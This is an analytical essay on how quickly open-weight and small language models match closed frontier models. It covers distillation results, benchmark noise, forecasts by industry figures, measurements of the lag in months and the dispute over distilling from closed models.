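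A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics that the base model hadn't already seen, so *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same model, takes the result to mean that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. Correct answers seem to have mattered less than one might expect, since a grader judged only 53.6% of the training answers to be right. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the strong base model and the written-out reasoning. This fits the Berkeley study's findings on base models and on imitating a single skill.

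### How well the gains held up

An AIME exam has 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, and budget forcing had helped s1 answer two more questions correctly. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each and found that scores on such short tests typically varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Changing the hardware could shift a score by up to 8 points.

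They then retested many published models under the same conditions. Several groups had reported large improvements from adding reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the retests, most of these gains disappeared or were too small to distinguish from chance, with DeepScaleR the one clear exception. Gains from fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning held up much better.

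Their figures can also be used to check DeepSeek's own claims, because the 2025 AIME took place after DeepSeek released its models, so the questions can't have been in the training data.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 52.3 | 39.0 |

All the scores are lower on the newer exam, but distillation added about 17 points to the smaller model's score and 30 to the larger one's on both exams. If the gain had come from memorized questions, it would have been larger on the old exam. Some of the gain comes from a higher limit on answer length, since the distilled models could write about 32,000 tokens per answer and the undistilled ones only about 4,000.

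The 1,000-example recipe worked less well on smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter version of s1 scored 19.0% on AIME 2024, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning. OpenThinker2, fine-tuned from the same model on a much larger set of reasoning samples, reached 53.0%.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that small models learned less from long reasoning than from short, simple solutions. They fine-tuned ten models on one kind or the other, using 7,500 mathematics problems, and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.0 after training on long reasoning and 59.3 after training on short solutions, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 27.0 and 34.2. Long reasoning became more effective than short solutions somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model did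 better with a mixture of one long example for every four short ones than with either kind alone.

Two differences may explain why DeepSeek still succeeded at 1.5 billion parameters. It used about a hundred times as many samples, and it started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. Li and colleagues found a much smaller penalty for such specialized models, and suspected that small general models know too little about the subject to follow a strong teacher. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) raises the similar possibility that a small model lacks information that more reasoning cannot recover.

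Li and colleagues also noticed that long reasoning mainly changed how often the student models used words such as "wait" and "but". In that respect it resembled the imitation of 2023, but writing "wait" and then checking the last step can lead to a right answer, which writing tidy lists can't.

### Who revised their view

Clark had been guarded about Tencent's model in November 2024, but on 27 January 2025 he wrote in *Import AI 397* that R1 guaranteed the spread of AI capabilities. He thought most people had overlooked the distilled models. He argued that if 800,000 samples can turn an existing model into a strong reasoner, a government that wants to control AI has to control access to such samples as well as chips. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, which made copying harder, but anyone could now generate samples with R1, a change he called a "one-way ratchet".

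Clark added the condition that one needs a good model to start with. The later studies support him, and they suggest that "any" model was too strong a claim for the smallest ones. The s1 team's samples came from a closed model whose reasoning Google let users see, so this kind of knowledge was already spreading without R1. Clark was arguing about how far an existing ability can spread, and he didn't claim that the followers would reach the frontier.

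Altman's change of mind is the most quoted, but it is smaller than it looks. In June 2023 an Indian investor asked him whether three very good engineers with $10 million could build something substantial. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025), he answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He added that their job was to try anyway, and that he believed both things.

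After R1, people shared the clip of Altman as a failed prediction, because DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. Epoch AI found about $5.3 million plausible for the main training run, but that covers only the rented computing for a single run, not the earlier experiments, the staff or the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Three engineers with $10 million could have made something like s1 but not V3, so R1 doesn't refute what Altman said.

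Sam Altman lowered his forecast of OpenAI's lead. In an online question session on 31 January 2025, he said OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He also thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, though he said changing this was not its highest priority.

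In Delhi on 5 February, Storyboard18 reported, Altman said that people had taken his 2023 remark out of context. He now called staying at the frontier of pretrained models "expensive" rather than "hopeless", and still expected costs there to keep rising exponentially. But he thought distillation and small models had progressed, so he now expected a shorter lead. Small reasoning models were still "not cheap" to train, he said, but "doable".

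### Those who thought R1 changed little

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek was roughly where one should have expected it to be. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the previous year's leading American models, by a margin equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. By that reasoning, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models (1/4 × 1/2). Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepSeek's $6 million was on the trend at best. Amodei described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

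R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did, because adding the reasoning stage had probably been very cheap. Companies had only just begun to spend money on reinforcement learning, and he thought that several of them could make good reasoning models for the moment, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" once spending grew. Amodei was defending export controls and runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he had reasons to play down the release. His cost estimate is also a guess. Still, his argument is good, and it is compatible with other companies quickly catching up to any fixed level. If costs fall fourfold a year, many others can soon afford to build last year's best model, while the leaders spend the savings on better ones.

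Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on producing an o1-level model and acknowledged that it had independently found some of the same core ideas. But he thought the reaction was overblown, especially about cost. He argued that as distillation improves, making an existing ability cheaper and creating a new one become increasingly separate problems, and success at the first doesn't imply success at the second. OpenAI planned to spend heavily on both base models and reasoning. Chen had an obvious interest in making this argument too, but DeepSeek's own comparison at 32 billion parameters also supports it.

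Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, also saw nothing new in R1, but he thought catching up had always been fairly easy, whereas Amodei expected it to become hard again. His article *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* called the model "just the latest data point" in a pattern that went back to GPT-2. Each time OpenAI advanced by scaling up, he argued, others matched the result within a few years at most and typically within months, usually for much less money because they could build on published methods. He concluded that the United States could not keep a monopoly on advanced AI, but he still wanted strict controls on chips because reasoning models need a lot of computing whenever people use them. He argued mostly from experience and conceded that some of his claims needed more evidence.

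In October 2024, before R1 existed, the State of AI Report similarly predicted that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a hit, because R1 outperformed o1 on AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. R1 led by less than one percentage point on each of the three, and o1 was ahead on several other tests, so "matched" is fairer than "surpassed". However, only o1-preview was available at the time of the forecast, and R1 beat that version by 35 points on AIME.

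The forecast was about open models of any size. The same report also made a prediction closer to small models, that strong results from Apple's research would speed up the move towards AI that runs on personal devices. The report later graded this prediction a miss because Apple had shipped on-device AI features, but its research hadn't done much to drive the trend.

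## Did the renewed belief in fast catching up hold?

The belief mostly held for open-weight models. Since R1, they have usually matched the best closed models of three to ten months earlier, depending on the test. But they haven't overtaken closed models, and it isn't clear that the lag has shortened since January 2025. Small models are further behind. Published figures vary a lot, partly because there are several reasonable ways to measure the lag.

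### How to measure a lag

One common method works backward from an open model's score:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with at least the same score

How far Llama 3.1 405B lagged depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, 497 days (about 16 months) after GPT-4. Bedor's *Is the Future of AI Local?* gives the same 16-month lag for MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4%. But Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, and Anthropic released it in March 2024, only about four months before Llama.

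Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the formula to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The 71-day and 16-month figures are both right. People waited about 16 months for a downloadable model at GPT-4's level, but Llama 3.1 405B was better than GPT-4, and closed models had reached its level only ten weeks earlier. Epoch AI uses a more lenient rule, under which an open model has caught up if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. By that rule, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

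In Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind closed models, almost twice as far as Llama 3.1 405B, although it caused much more excitement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in December 2026 with a score of 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so the companies' internal lead may be longer.

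### Open-weight models since R1

Epoch AI's measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to match closed ones at every level of the index that both had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, which it reported as "around 3", with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated, for each day of the year so far, how long ago the closed frontier had last been no better than that day's best open model. The average was four months. Like the first study, this one used a lenient rule, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raised the lag to six months. Since the two studies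 averaged differently, the change from three to four months is weak evidence that the gap grew.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found longer lags. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Across about 110 crossings, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

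The difference is most likely because developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar tasks. Another possible reason is that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep their questions secret, and these hosts sometimes run a model slightly wrong. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could raise its own models' scores. Still, the private scores are probably the better guide to ordinary use. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's tools are better.

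Researchers have also measured narrower skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists studies of hacking and of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Measurement | Basis | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities Index, 2023 to 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
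| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | about 3 months |

### Is the lag getting shorter?

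In August 2026, SemiAnalysis concluded that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era. It divided AI development into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), chose new benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. They took roughly a year and a half to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the first model of the agentic era.

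SemiAnalysis's finding that the lag nearly halved, from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 in the agentic era, seems to contradict the analysis of 17 benchmarks, in which the lag has grown since R1. The main reason is probably that the two analyses count R1 differently. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1-preview, so SemiAnalysis measured the lag up to May 2025, when DeepSeek released an improved R1. The threshold method used for the 17 benchmarks counts every level that R1 did reach, and for those the lag behind o1-preview was only 4.3 months. If SemiAnalysis had used 4.3 months for the reasoning era, it would have found that the lag grew slightly in the agentic era.

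SemiAnalysis's trend also rests on only three numbers, one for each era. Each number is the time taken to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have usually released better ones. The threshold method has many more data points, but it depends on judgments about which models would have crossed a threshold first if all of them had been tested. The public benchmarks in that analysis show the same trend as the private ones, so private tests explain why its lags are longer but not why they grow.

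Other evidence is mixed. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) found that open models took 13 to 18 months to match GPT-4 on three older benchmarks, but at most seven months to match GPT-4o. The benchmarks are public, and the developers reported many of the scores themselves. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking in earlier internal evaluations, so the gap on hacking has narrowed. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reported that open models had still not matched o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

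The lag clearly fell between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has probably moved up and down without a strong trend. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, puts the lag since R1 at 3 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index. It adds that such comparisons run models in simple, standardized test programs, while people use them in more elaborate coding tools that developers have trained the models on. The lag in everyday use might therefore differ from the measured one.

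### Small models

None of this helps much in judging small models, because the leading open-weight models have become enormous. In July 2026 Willison reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 40 top gaming graphics cards.

The most careful estimate for small models is from August 2025, when Epoch AI asked what a person could run on a single gaming card. The card must hold the model's weights, at about 0.54 bytes per parameter after compression, and roughly 8.6 gigabytes of other data. This leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on a card with 24 gigabytes and about 40 billion on one with 32. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best models within these limits and another to the frontier, and measured the average distance between the lines:

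| Measure | Lag of small models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| User votes on LM Arena | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after the full o1 scored 75%.

In 2023 Vicuna had done better with voters than on tests of knowledge, but by 2025 small models were closest to the frontier on exam questions and furthest behind in users' votes on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, which would explain some of the difference. However, small models were gaining faster in the votes, by 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

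Data from 2026 suggest a similar lag. In the data behind Epoch AI's May study, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores 145. The first closed model clearly above that was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, with 147. By the strict rule, the small model was about ten months behind, compared with six months for the best open-weight models of any size. The uncertainty is large, since the 90% interval for the Qwen model's score runs from 141 to 151.

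Small models improved quickly during 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave the best open model under 32 billion parameters a score of 42 on its Intelligence Index. The best larger open model scored 51 and the best closed ones 57. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this 27-billion-parameter model, with its score of 52, was one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The index's tests change between versions, so the 10-point rise may not be exact, but the small model had almost closed the gap with much larger open ones.

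That comparison looks less favorable on the Progress Index, which Raschka used because it puts older and newer models on a common scale. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed Nanbeige4.3-33B as the best small model, at 306. By December, Artificial Analysis had revised that score to 299, just below two newer models at 300. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5 had already reached at least 323 on 9 June, so on this index the best small models were at least six months behind the closed frontier, about twice as far behind as the open-weight leader.

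A better laptop narrows the gap a little. In May 2026, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compared the best open models that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as Willison's laptop had. The top score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47 in two years, which left it only ten points below the best closed model of the month before. The article describes this rise as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but that calculation isn't meaningful, because a model with 20 points isn't twice as intelligent as one with 10.

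Small models still seem weakest in breadth of knowledge. In RedMonk's data, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rose from 15% on grade-school mathematics in 2023 to 93% in 2026, but the smaller models never got much above 70% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. RedMonk concluded that small models compete well in specialized areas but lag in general performance. Epoch AI's figures for small models come mostly from public benchmarks. If small models' results drop as much on private tests as those of large open models, they probably lag by a year or more in ordinary use.

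### Why followers don't overtake

Open developers have matched one closed model after another without taking the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, suggests that the reason is computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two leading Chinese developers of open models, combined. To make up for that, a poorer company needs methods that help it much more than they help its richer rivals, because methods that help both equally leave the gap at tenfold.

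Ho considers three such methods. The first, inventing better algorithms, is the only one that could put a follower ahead. Scarcity does push poorer companies to be efficient, as DeepSeek has been. But testing new algorithms takes a lot of computing power, and the richest companies can also pay the highest salaries, so Ho expects them to invent more, if anything.

The second way to catch up is to copy what the leaders invent. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open models. And even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the leaders would have made further progress.

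The third is distillation, which means training on the leaders' outputs. Ho guesses from patchy evidence that it can reduce the computing a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. If it saved a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage in computing would shrink to 2.5. Distillation also works less well as the student model gets smaller, which may limit its use for bringing frontier abilities to phones. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

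A simple model shows why this leads to a steady lag. If followers always reach the leaders' level after a delay *d*, and the leaders improve at a rate *r*, the followers are always *r* × *d* behind. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. With a six-month delay, the faster rate gives a gap of 7 points, close to the 8 that Epoch AI measured in 2026, while the slower rate would give a gap of 3. So the lag in months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows.

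### The dispute over distillation

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "distillation attacks", meaning training on Claude's outputs without permission. It called distillation a legitimate method in general, but said competitors could use it to acquire another company's abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost".

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, objected to the term in his Interconnects article *The distillation panic*. He agreed that some Chinese companies get around the limits on closed models, for instance to extract reasoning that the developer meant to hide, and that the United States should stop this. But he would call it jailbreaking or abuse, because nearly everyone distills. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo from a mix of open and closed ones. Asked in court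 whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Lambert feared that the bill and executive order then under discussion in Washington would hurt American academics and small companies more than Chinese developers.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells Claude's outputs and Lambert's own models depend on distillation. They disagree more about policy than about the facts. The factual question is how far open models would fall behind without access to closed ones. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Lambert thought that amount could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But a model also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power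 for experiments than for final training runs, which would be unlikely if they were only copying.

Cutting off access would therefore probably lengthen the lag, but not bring back the gaps of 2023. It would affect small models less directly, because their developers can distill from large open models instead. Lambert also relays the writer Kevin Xu's argument that a ban could backfire in the long run by pushing companies to learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, which they may never do if they keep relying on distillation.

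### How the earlier expectations fared

In his memo, Sernau expected open source to win the race, but more than three years later it hasn't. He was right that a lead at any fixed level of ability doesn't last long. But the strongest open models now come from companies that train models with a trillion parameters or more, not from hobbyists who improve small ones every day. Mostaque's prediction that closed models would stay ahead has held so far.

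The pessimists of 2024 were right that money matters but misjudged its effects. Schmidt thought the gap was growing when, measured in months, it was shrinking. Zuckerberg had hoped Llama would become the most advanced family of models, but that didn't happen either. SemiAnalysis describes Llama 4 as the release that ended the optimism about open models that R1 had created, and Meta offered its next flagship, Muse Spark, only through its own service.

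Brundage's forecast has been the most accurate of those made after R1, since others have kept matching each advance within months. Altman expected a shorter lead, and it has been shorter than GPT-4's was, though it hasn't clearly shrunk further. Amodei thought several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only for a short time. That was too pessimistic about the followers, since several Chinese companies still release strong ones. But he and Chen were right that making existing abilities cheaper wouldn't be enough to take the lead.

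The optimists were right that small models would quickly catch up with a given frontier model. By February 2026, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had passed o1 on Epoch AI's index, 14 months after OpenAI released the full version of o1. But by then Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 12 points ahead of the Qwen model, or about ten months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.
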